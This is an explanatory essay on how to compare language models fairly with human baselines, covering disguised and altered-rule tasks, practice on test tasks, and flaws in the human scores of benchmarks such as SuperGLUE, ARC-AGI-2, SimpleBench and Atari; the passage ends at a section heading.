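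*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports much larger drops in score when logic questions were disguised. Across four kinds of task, average scores were 41 to 49 percent lower than on the plain versions, for models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One disguise replaced the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Two computer science students confirmed that the plain and disguised questions meant the same thing. But anyone solving the disguised version has to translate the planets back into numbers first, which would slow a person down too. We therefore can't tell from the drop how much the models had relied on familiar wording.

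### Changing the rules

A designer can go further and change the rules of a familiar task. Base 9, for instance, has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 35 and 48, a solver adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so they write 4 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 84, compared with 83 in ordinary arithmetic. A model that has only memorised many base-10 sums will tend to give the wrong answer, while one that understands carrying should be able to adapt.

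In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tests on this principle. Besides arithmetic, they changed the starting positions of chess pieces, the tuning of guitars and the way a programming language numbers items in a list. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of the time. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

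A model might fail because it ignored the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simple comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse on the main task. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that exposure to a base mattered more than its distance from 10, but it doesn't show that the models had stored the answers. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which Wu and colleagues saw as a sign of memorisation. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and it is hard to believe that the model had memorised the sum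 of each. It may have learned a method that it carried out more reliably in base 10, as a person would.

Altered rules can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Base 11 requires an extra digit, for example, and a musician may work out a tune in an unusual key by recalling it in the usual one and then transposing. Altered rules can also be less novel than the designer hopes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rotated drawings of common objects, which they used in another test, probably exist online. Base-9 arithmetic has since become a benchmark task. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs ordinary sums with versions in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The altered rules will be familiar to a model trained on such data.

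Two well-known tests from 2024 made smaller changes, starting from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics word problems. GSM1k consists of new problems that people wrote in the same style. Some models did noticeably worse on these than on the originals, while the strongest models scored about the same on both. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned existing problems into templates and varied details such as the numbers, and scores again tended to fall. Both tests guard against memorised items, but models may still benefit from practice because the new problems are of the same kind as the old ones.

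### Comparing familiar and disguised versions

Wu and colleagues did not test people on their altered tasks. They suspected that people might do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time to think. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of a model's drop in score comes from unfamiliarity and how much comes from the altered task being harder for everyone.

A paired design supplies the missing comparison. The designer makes two versions of each question, one familiar and one disguised, which need the same reasoning. Models can answer both versions in separate sessions. A person who solved one version would have a head start on the other, so chance decides which one each person gets. In a hypothetical result, the scores might look like this:

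| | Familiar version | Disguised version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| People | 80 | 75 | 5 |

People lost 5 points, and we can take that as an estimate of how much harder the disguise makes the task. If the model suffered equally from the added difficulty, 5 of its 20 lost points have the same explanation. The remaining 15 may reflect its familiarity with the original:

(90 − 70) − (80 − 75) = 15

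The subtraction assumes that the disguise adds the same difficulty, in points, for the model as for people, and that people gained nothing from familiarity. Often neither assumption is exactly true. If the disguise produces strings that are awkward for models to process, the model loses more than 5 points for reasons unrelated to familiarity, and familiarity accounts for less than 15, so 15 is usually best read as an upper limit. But familiarity could account for more than 15 if the disguise strains human memory more than it strains the model, or if people also recognised the familiar version.

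A drop measured in percentage points can be misleading near the ends of the scale. A group that scores 3 percent on the familiar version can't lose 5 points on the disguised one, however hard it is.

For a claim of superhuman performance, the scores on the disguised version matter more than the subtraction. The model beats people by 10 points on the familiar version but trails them by 5 on the disguised one. The 10-point lead doesn't support a claim that the model is better than people at working out answers from the material provided.

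### An example with invented spelling

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of comparison to 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in a language the student is unlikely to know, with translations, and asks for new translations or forms. An earlier benchmark, *LINGOLY*, had used such puzzles in mostly rare or extinct languages to limit contamination. But some of the languages are common, and *Think Fast* (2026), a later study that uses the disguised puzzles, notes that memorised knowledge makes the translation problems in those languages trivial.

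The disguise changes the spelling of the language and removes clues such as its name. It can't swap letters at random, because a puzzle may depend on patterns in the spelling. In one puzzle, the Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz after *e* or *i*, -suz after *o* or *u*, -süz after *ö* or *ü*, and -sız after *a* or *ı*. The solver has to discover these pairs. The new spelling may exchange one pair for another, but splitting a pair would destroy the pattern and perhaps make the puzzle unsolvable. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle, and a program used them to make up to six disguised versions of it. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and found that every puzzle in it could still be solved with the same reasoning.

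The best models scored about 59 percent on the originals. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, got the top score on the disguised versions, 48 percent. It scored 81 percent on the easiest puzzles and no more than 31 percent on the hardest. Scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 57 on the Italian one. For a few puzzles, including a Navajo one, scores were higher on some disguised versions than on the original.

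Khouja and colleagues ran several checks for the cause of the drop. When they removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8 percent of the original questions correctly, in some cases by translating straight into Welsh, but only 2 percent of the disguised ones. They also obtained five competition puzzles not yet published online. Disguising these lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 25 percent to 15 percent, and GPT-4o's from 16 percent to 9 percent. Neither model could have memorised the solutions, so the gap does not depend on contamination. Knowledge of the languages or difficulty added by the disguise could explain it.

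Part of that difficulty might come from the way models split text into tokens. Tokenisers learn from common text, so changing the spelling would lower scores most in widely spoken languages. Prior knowledge of the language would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, Khouja and colleagues split the puzzle language into single letters for one model, Aya 23. Its score on the disguised puzzles did not improve. This is only weak evidence against the token explanation, because the model scored just 5 percent to begin with and had not been trained on text split into letters.

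The human check tested 172 people on six of the easier puzzles, and each person saw either an original or a disguised version. The averages below come from the appendix on this experiment, and the model averages cover all the models in the study.

| | Original spelling | New spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 points |
| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 points |

The models scored about 6 points higher than people on the original puzzles and 1 point lower on the disguised versions. Their scores therefore fell about 7 points more than people's, a difference that familiarity might explain. However, the paper's main text gives different averages for the same six puzzles, with models falling from 45 percent to 37, and reports that models trained to reason at length lost only about as much as people. On those figures, familiarity would explain about 3 points for the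 average model and almost nothing for the reasoning models. The two sets of averages presumably cover different models or runs, and the conclusion depends heavily on which set is used.

The human drop is also uncertain. Its standard error in the main statistical model is about 3 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12. Half the participants did no better than guessing. Those with disguised puzzles also tended to give up sooner, though this difference could be chance, so part of the drop may reflect less effort rather than greater difficulty. People also had some useful knowledge, since one puzzle included Latin words such as *populum*, which an English speaker can connect with "population". The experiment shows that a disguise can make a task harder for people who never knew the language, but it doesn't measure that effect precisely enough to subtract it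 with confidence.

Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result across the versions of each question. GPT-5 gets 29 percent on this measure, and they take the drop as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Some of the drop comes from the scoring rule itself, which would lower people's scores too. A test-taker who answers each version correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get all seven versions right only 21 percent of the time.

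Even a perfectly disguised puzzle keeps the logic of the original, whose solution is public. A model that had read the official explanation of the Turkish puzzle might look for paired vowels in the disguised version. To remove this advantage, the designer has to invent new grammar as well as new spelling.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Using a new grammar would not remove the advantage of a model that has practised on thousands of other linguistics puzzles. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this practice training on the test task, and distinguish it from training on the test data, which everyone agrees is wrong. Developers may train models on the task deliberately, by adding questions and answers to the pretraining data, or indirectly, by choosing training data that raises benchmark scores.

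To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models that had only been pretrained, some before November 2023 and some after. With equal computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 for multiple choice and 600,000 for mathematics. The older models caught up, and the differences shrank to half a point.

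The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by giving some of the older models extra practice. This raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. Giving all the models further practice then removed the gap. On two other tests, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. The results are for pretrained models that predate the recent growth of reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may now be quite different.

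Practice has become easier to obtain since then, because public generators such as Reasoning Gym and Reasoning Core can supply unlimited puzzles and rewards for reinforcement learning. If a researcher uses one of them to compare a model with people, a secret seed will ensure that the questions are new, but the model may already have solved a million similar ones, while the people have just read the instructions for the first time.

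Training a model on puzzles like those in the test isn't obviously unfair. People practise too, and we don't dismiss a chess player's strength because it took years of study. A model that solves new puzzles after training on old ones has learned to solve them, unlike a model that has memorised the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this training with preparation for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. The researchers similarly propose giving every model the same preparation, because they doubt that anyone can detect or prevent practice.

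The case against allowing extensive practice is that researchers often use an invented task to measure a more general skill, which is coping with unfamiliar rules. After extensive practice, the rules are familiar, and a high score shows only that the training worked. Models also get far more practice than people do. A person solving one problem a minute for eight hours a day would need 1,250 days to get through the 600,000 mathematics exercises that each model received. An expert may well spend that much time on mathematics or chess, but nobody spends it on a newly invented puzzle.

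I think both positions are right, but about different claims. A model's practice is no more objectionable than that of trained experts if the claim is that it outscores them at a stated task, provided the experts have had a real chance to train. But practice on the same family of tasks undermines the claim that the model is better at learning or reasoning about something new, even when every test item is fresh.

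Preparing people and models equally is harder than preparing different models equally. Researchers can't give a person 600,000 exercises, and they often can't retrain a commercial model or find out what it was trained on. They can give human participants practice, and they can invent a family of rules that no public generator covers. But they can safely claim that the rules are new only for the first models tested, because developers of later models can build a generator for that family too.

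## Choosing and testing the people

The meaning of a human score depends on the practice participants get, whom researchers recruit and exclude, what they pay, and how they combine many people's answers into a single number. These choices can change the human score by more than the gap between the model and the people, so a claim of superhuman performance is unclear unless it describes the people the model beat.

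### Human scores on two language benchmarks

SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks published in 2019, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. SQuAD tests whether a reader can find the answer to a question in a passage. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues traced how researchers had obtained the human scores for both. The best models of the time, from 2023 or earlier, beat those scores on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD. The model scores are now outdated, but the mistakes made in obtaining the human scores are still easy to make with any model.

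| Task | Questions people answered | How their answers became one score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | Not given |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five people | $17 |
| MultiRC | All 166 | Majority vote of four people | Unknown |
| Six other SuperGLUE tasks | 100 each | Majority vote of five people | $23.75 |
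| SQuAD 1.1 | All | One person's answer, marked against other people's | $9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | All | Majority vote | $10.50 |

The models answered every question, while people usually answered a small sample. In BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, people answered 100 questions, or 3 percent of the test. They scored 89.0 on those, and the best model scored 92.4 on the full test. A score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so people might well have matched the model if they had answered the rest.

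The table also mixes individuals' average scores with majority-vote scores. In Word in Context, people judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and their average score was 80 percent. A majority vote of five such people would score 94 percent if their mistakes were independent, and even half of that gain would exceed most of the gaps between models and people on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. A model that trails people on one task and beats them on another may have been compared with a majority vote on the first and an average individual on the second.

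SQuAD 1.1 probably underestimated human performance. Researchers scored one person's answer to each question against the answers others gave. Two readers who agree about the answer may still select slightly different words from the passage, and an exact-match score counts that as an error. Models led people by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, where the human answer was chosen by vote, although SQuAD 2.0 also added questions with no answer.

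Screening also changes the human reference score. For the six tasks grouped together in the table, online workers first practised, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. The human score therefore comes from a vote among the better half of trained workers, which sets a much higher standard than an average person's score would. This is fine if researchers report it clearly, but they need to screen people on separate questions. If they keep the top scorers on the test itself, some of those scores will overstate people's ability because they were lucky.

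Low pay may have had the opposite effect. Workers on the tenth SuperGLUE task, ReCoRD, numbered 2,257 and earned an average of $3.60 an hour. People scored 91.7 on the task and the best model scored 96.4. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the pay could be one reason for the gap, which is plausible but unproven. We would need an experiment with the same task at two rates of pay to find out how much the higher rate increases effort.

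Because of these and other faults, Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that neither people nor models could claim to be better. They recommend that researchers train and motivate people properly, describe who they were, and publish each person's answers. Publishing the answers is particularly useful because other researchers can then calculate the average, the vote and the best person's score from the same data.

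### How people scored both 53 and 100 percent

Such scores can be far apart, as they are on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The player sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People wrote the puzzles one by one, without a generator, but the rules are invented and need no specialist knowledge.

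*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large human test. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked individually at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They came from a wide range of occupations, and neither occupation nor self-reported skill in programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted their scores.

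The table compares five human scores on ARC-AGI-2 with the scores of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini Deep Think. The model scores and the lowest human score come from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that criticises how the benchmark's leaderboard presents human performance.

| Human reference | Human score | GPT-5.2 (52.9%) | Gemini Deep Think (85%) |
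|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the puzzles used to rank models (estimate) | 53% or lower | About level | Ahead |
| Average given on the benchmark's website | 60% | Behind | Ahead |
| Share of all attempts at test grids that succeeded | 66% | Behind | Ahead |
| Average success rate per puzzle | 75% | Behind | Ahead |
| Share of puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Behind | Behind |

Developers have released stronger models since, but the table shows that whether a model beats people can depend entirely on which human score it is compared with. The 53 percent is the most relevant average, because it covers the same 120 puzzles as the model scores. It is a rough estimate, though. The post takes it from a chart showing that about 4.8 people solved the typical puzzle, and assumes that nine or ten people tried each one. Chollet and colleagues give a range of two to ten, so the true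 average would be higher if fewer people tried. The post argues that the 75 percent is higher mainly because it includes easier puzzles meant for training models, and it could not establish which puzzles the 60 percent covers.

The selection of puzzles guaranteed the 100 percent score. The designers tried out far more puzzles than they needed and discarded those that fewer than two people had solved. The score therefore shows only that some people can solve each puzzle, and even that is slightly uncertain. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, at least two will succeed about a quarter of the time, so some puzzles that are too hard for most people will have passed.

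A group can also reach nearly 100 percent without a strong player in it. Suppose nine people each have an independent 53 percent chance of solving any given puzzle. Almost 99 percent of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them. But the group could not hand in a test with that score without knowing which members were right on each puzzle. A majority vote avoids this problem because it needs only the answers.

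The human score of 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, came from one person. Two people tried the private puzzles, scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved every puzzle. Little is known about them, but they were not typical. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 76 percent on the public training puzzles and 64 percent on the harder public evaluation set. About ten people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8 percent of cases. A leaderboard that lists 98 percent for the first version and 100 percent for the second makes the second look slightly easier for people, although the designers deliberately made it harder.

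The averages may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that a person looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. According to the forum post, people who have 90 minutes and get $5 for each solution earn the most by skipping hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. If someone skips a puzzle after ten seconds for this reason, it still counts as a failed attempt. To find out what people can solve, a designer should give everyone a fixed set of questions and pay for accuracy on the whole set.

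### A baseline of nine people

SimpleBench has a much smaller human sample. Its designers compare models with nine people, who scored 83.7 percent on average. The benchmark has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them with a trick. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the maker of a web browser, the nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 questions. That makes about 225 human answers, or roughly one per question, whereas the models answer every question five times. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page calls the human baseline provisional.

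For a long time the small sample hardly mattered, because people were so far ahead. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4 percent. Claude Fable reached 81.9 percent in June 2026, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko. The SimpleBench website still lists this as the top score and says that people are ahead of every model. But Tabbit, which marks its figures as unverified, lists newer results from the leaderboard as of 8 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6.

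If the figures are right, two models have passed the human average and a third is a tenth of a point below it, but none of these differences means much. If individual people's scores typically vary by about 10 points, an average of nine people has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so the average for all people like them could be from 76 to 91 percent. The designers would have to recruit more people to get a more representative sample. Giving the same nine people more questions would only measure those nine more accurately.

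A baseline of nine people is enough to show that people understand the questions and do much better than a model that scores 42. It can't support the claim that a model scoring 86.6 is superhuman, even if "superhuman" only means better than the average person. It also provides very little evidence about how well the best people can do. Each person answered 25 questions, so someone with a perfect score may be unusually good or may have drawn an easy set.

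### A games tester and the world records

The choice between ordinary and exceptional people was at the centre of a dispute over Atari video games, which researchers used for years to test reinforcement learning. In 2015, DeepMind presented a program called DQN and compared it with a person whom Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes as a professional games tester. The tester had practised each game for about two hours. Researchers then adopted this scale for later programs:

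100 × (program's score − random play) / (tester's score − random play)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the tester scores 100. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median score of about 200 across the games, which looks clearly superhuman.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the tester's score with the human world record for each of 58 games. The median world record was about 4,400 on the original scale, so in a typical game the record holder's lead over random play was 44 times the tester's. On the new scale, where the record counts as 100, Rainbow's median fell from 200 to 4.2 for the same play, and the program beat the record in only two games. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual baseline a beginner's. The tester played games for a living, but was still new to each game after two hours of practice.

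The world records are a better reference for a claim to beat the best people, but they put programs at a disadvantage. A record is the best single result from a huge number of games by many players, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged a program's score over 100 games. A record holder's average would be lower than the record. Some records also took hours of play, while programs had usually played for only 30 minutes. The fairest comparison would have been with the average score of several record holders under the same time limit, but nobody had that figure.

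By 2020, researchers had a program that beat the human tester on all 57 games in a standard set, and they described it as superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disagreed, arguing that a superhuman program should exceed people in both final performance and learning efficiency. Performance and efficiency are better treated as separate claims, because a program that needs a hundred times as much practice as a person can still end up as the better player.

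### Tasks that nobody has mastered

Unlike Atari games, which have record holders, a newly invented task has no experts, so everyone who takes the test is a beginner. If a model beats them, it may be because people are bad at the task or because these people have had too little practice. Researchers can choose between three kinds of participants, and each kind supports a different claim.

Novices read the instructions, try a few examples and take the test. They are cheap to recruit, and they are the right comparison group for the claim that a model handles new rules better than people do, provided the model is also new to that kind of task.

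Researchers can instead train people until they stop improving. This is the closest substitute for experts, but it is expensive and works only if the generator can supply enough fresh questions. People may need many hours to discover a good method. For example, a person new to the A/B source with hidden states may begin by guessing each letter about as often as it appears, later learn to repeat the last letter, and only then realise that a single B after a long run of A's is probably an exception.

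The third option is to recruit experts in a related skill, such as linguists for an invented language or statisticians for the A/B source. They start with useful methods, as does a model trained on the same family of tasks. But their skill may not transfer, and some of their habits may get in the way. For example, a chess master who plays a variant with altered rules has to resist moves that are normally good. Researchers should check that these recruits outperform novices at the new task before calling them experts at it.

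A learning curve helps distinguish these claims. To plot one, the researcher gives each person a series of blocks of, say, 50 new questions at constant difficulty, and shows the correct answer after each question. The horizontal axis shows the number of questions completed, usually best on a logarithmic scale because people tend to improve quickly at first and slowly later. The vertical axis shows the score, rescaled between chance and the ceiling. A model that does not learn during the test appears as a horizontal line. A model that receives worked examples in its prompt has its own curve, plotted against the number of examples.

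For example, the average person's rescaled score might be 0.30 in the first block, 0.55 after 200 questions and 0.62 after 800, while the model scores 0.50 throughout. A study that ended after the first block would find that the model is far better than the average person, but one that continued for another few hours would find that the average person is better. Both findings would be correct, and the learning curve shows that they differ because people improve with practice.

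The plot should include a line for each person as well as the average. People often improve suddenly when they notice a pattern, and averaging sudden improvements that happen at different times makes them look like steady progress. The average can also rise because weaker participants get discouraged and leave. The simplest way to avoid this is to pay people mainly for finishing the study and to show a separate curve for those who finished.

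A single flat or falling block of questions is weak evidence that someone has stopped improving. A person whose true accuracy is 70 percent will often score anywhere between 57 and 83 percent on a block of 50 questions. It is better to compare two long stretches, such as the last 200 questions and the 200 before them, and to stop when the average gain across participants is below a limit chosen in advance. Someone might still find a much better method the next day. Researchers can reduce this risk by teaching people the best known strategy once their scores level off. If their scores then jump, the earlier plateau was not the limit of their ability.

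### Participants who ask a model

People who take a test online can paste the questions into a chatbot. If they do, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot's performance. Suppose honest participants score 60 percent on average, and one in five participants copies answers from a chatbot that scores 90 percent. The reported human average will be 66 percent. If the chatbot scores 40 percent instead, the average will be 56 percent, which understates human performance.

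The best person's score is even more vulnerable, because a single cheat can set it. In the first case, anyone who copies every answer scores 90 and may well become the "best person tested". If that person copied from the model being tested, the two will tie, and the researchers may conclude that the model has reached the level of the best human.

Inventing a task keeps participants from looking up the answers but does little to stop them from using a chatbot, which can easily process a short text puzzle with complete rules. A bonus for correct answers makes honest participants try harder, but it also gives the others a reason to cheat.

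The most reliable way to stop participants from using AI is to supervise them in person, as ARC-AGI-2 did. This costs far more than online recruitment and limits the study to people who can get there. Online studies have weaker options. They can forbid the use of AI and explain why, block copying and pasting, and look for long answers submitted within seconds. They can also ask people afterwards whether they used a chatbot, and promise to pay them either way. Researchers can also give popular chatbots the same questions and look for participants who share their unusual mistakes. None of these measures catches someone who reads the questions aloud to a phone, so a small supervised group is useful as a comparison. If online participants score much higher than similar people tested in person, AI use is one likely reason.

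Before seeing the results, researchers need to decide which signs of cheating will exclude a participant. Otherwise they may be tempted to treat every surprisingly high human score as cheating, which would make it easier for a model to beat the remaining participants.

### What reports leave out

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any task. A report has to give the scores and their uncertainty, describe the sample of people, and explain how the researchers recruited them and obtained their performance, which would include instructions, training and pay. A report without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another comparison.

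*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. These reports were among the most detailed available then. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more of the reports, and 8 were met in full. Individual tests met fewer of the criteria that applied to them. The best-documented test in each report met, at least in part, 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing.

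The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference could have been due to chance. The original report showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of human experts.

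Even the added scores were not fully comparable. In a test on solving problems in virology experiments, the experts had to select every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. The experts' version was much harder, so part of Gemini's advantage on that test came from the question format.

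## Matching the conditions for people and models

Most differences in test conditions between people and models are harder to notice than the different question formats in the virology test. A person usually takes a test in one sitting and remembers the earlier questions, while a model is usually given each question in a new session. The surrounding software, called the harness, determines the model's prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, gave one model two very different scores on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day because the harnesses differed.

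| Condition | A common mismatch | Side it tends to help |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People can ask what a question means, while the model gets one fixed prompt | People |
| Worked examples | People practise first, while the model starts cold | People |
| Feedback | People find out whether each answer was right, while the model's sessions are separate | People |
| Input format | Both sides get a format that suits only one of them, such as a drawing or a long string of symbols | The side used to the format |
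| Time | People have a minute, in which the model can write pages of working | Model |
| Notes or other memory | The model can look back at everything in its prompt, while people have to remember it | Model |
| Tools | The model can run programs, while people have no calculator | Model |
| Attempts | The model gets credit for the best of several answers, while people answer once | Model |
| Cost | Researchers spend $50 on computation for a question and pay a person $1 to answer it | Model |

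Memory and tools could easily determine the result on the A/B source with hidden states. At the 200th letter, the model still has the previous 199 in its prompt. A person who sees the letters one at a time will remember only the latest ones, so showing the whole sequence on screen might raise human scores considerably. If the designer reveals the probabilities and lets the model run programs, it can implement the forward algorithm and reach the best possible score, as could a person who can program and has a laptop.

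Extra attempts can greatly raise a model's score. A model that solves a puzzle on 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The 89 percent figure is a reasonable score if the model can identify the correct attempt itself. If the scoring program uses the answer key to find it, the model gets help that the human participants did not have.

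Some of these mismatches can also disadvantage the model. A model that has to answer immediately, without writing out its working, may fail a problem it would otherwise solve. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare such limits to asking a student to solve a problem mentally when they could solve it with pen and paper.

### Performance and competence

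Identical conditions can still hinder one side more than the other. Psychologists face this problem when they compare adults with infants, or people with other animals. They distinguish performance, which is what a creature does in a test, from competence, which is the knowledge or ability behind it. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

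Babies may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, though. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak English, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

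Firestone describes several ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, using examples from image recognition. One is to give machines human limits. One team put a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition programs, then looked for changes to images that would still make the programs mistake a cat for a dog. The changes that worked also made people see a dog, at least at a glance.

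Researchers can also test people under a machine's constraints. Some programs that have to choose a label from a fixed list label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance.

Sometimes the fairest option is to give people and models different material. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Programs' accuracy seemed to fall gradually when experimenters selected the patches using human responses, but it collapsed as people's does when another team selected patches using the programs' responses.

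Language models face such obstacles too, including the way they split text into tokens. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Hu and Frank that tested whether models rate "every child has studied" above "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked to choose the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each. Asking for a choice also tests whether the model can interpret a question about grammar. But Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that some linguists object to comparing probabilities because researchers can't read equivalent ones from a person. Comparing probabilities may be the better measure of a model's grammatical knowledge, but it gives the model a way of answering that no human participant has.

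It isn't always clear which difficulties are unrelated to the ability being tested. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the player has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the drop in the models' scores as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the player to count positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a program.

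Both interpretations are possible, but someone who always blames an obstacle could excuse any failure. It is better to test the explanation, for example by numbering the letters of the shuffled alphabet for both people and models. If the models' scores recover, counting was probably the problem. If they stay low, the case for a weakness in analogy is stronger. The designer should also decide before the test whether counting is part of the ability being measured.

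Critics can also make machines look worse by comparing them with an inflated picture of human ability. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation". A critic might dismiss a model for dividing its guesses 70 to 30 on the A/B source without knowing that many people do the same. Testing real people guards against this, as long as researchers look equally hard for mistakes in people and models.

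### Training people but not models

A dispute about grammar shows how much a conclusion can depend on practice. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are on the table", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". The reader has to keep the outer clause in mind while finishing the one inside it.

Millière recounts how Lakretz and colleagues tested people on such sentences in 2021 and newer language models in 2022. One of the models, GPT-2-XL, handled short versions almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell below chance when the researchers added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet". They concluded that models with GPT-2-XL's design, which nearly all language models share, were fundamentally limited in handling long nested sentences.

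The people in the 2021 study received instructions, examples and feedback before the test, while the models received only the test sentences. In 2023, Lampinen repeated the test with the model Chinchilla and put several example sentences in the prompt before each test sentence, as a rough equivalent of the human training. Chinchilla then did better than the people had, even under the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after their training.

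Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt, so some of the improvement might come from the stronger model. But GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2-XL, did no better than chance on the hard sentences without examples. Chinchilla is unlikely to have learned English grammar from a few sentences. The examples probably helped it recognise what kind of sentence to expect, much as practice helped the people.

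Lampinen's result undermines the claim that models have a fundamental limit. It is weaker evidence that Chinchilla is better than people at grammar, because nobody knows how many examples in a prompt are equivalent to a training session with feedback. Learning curves for both people and models would help to settle this.

### Judging sentences or whole articles

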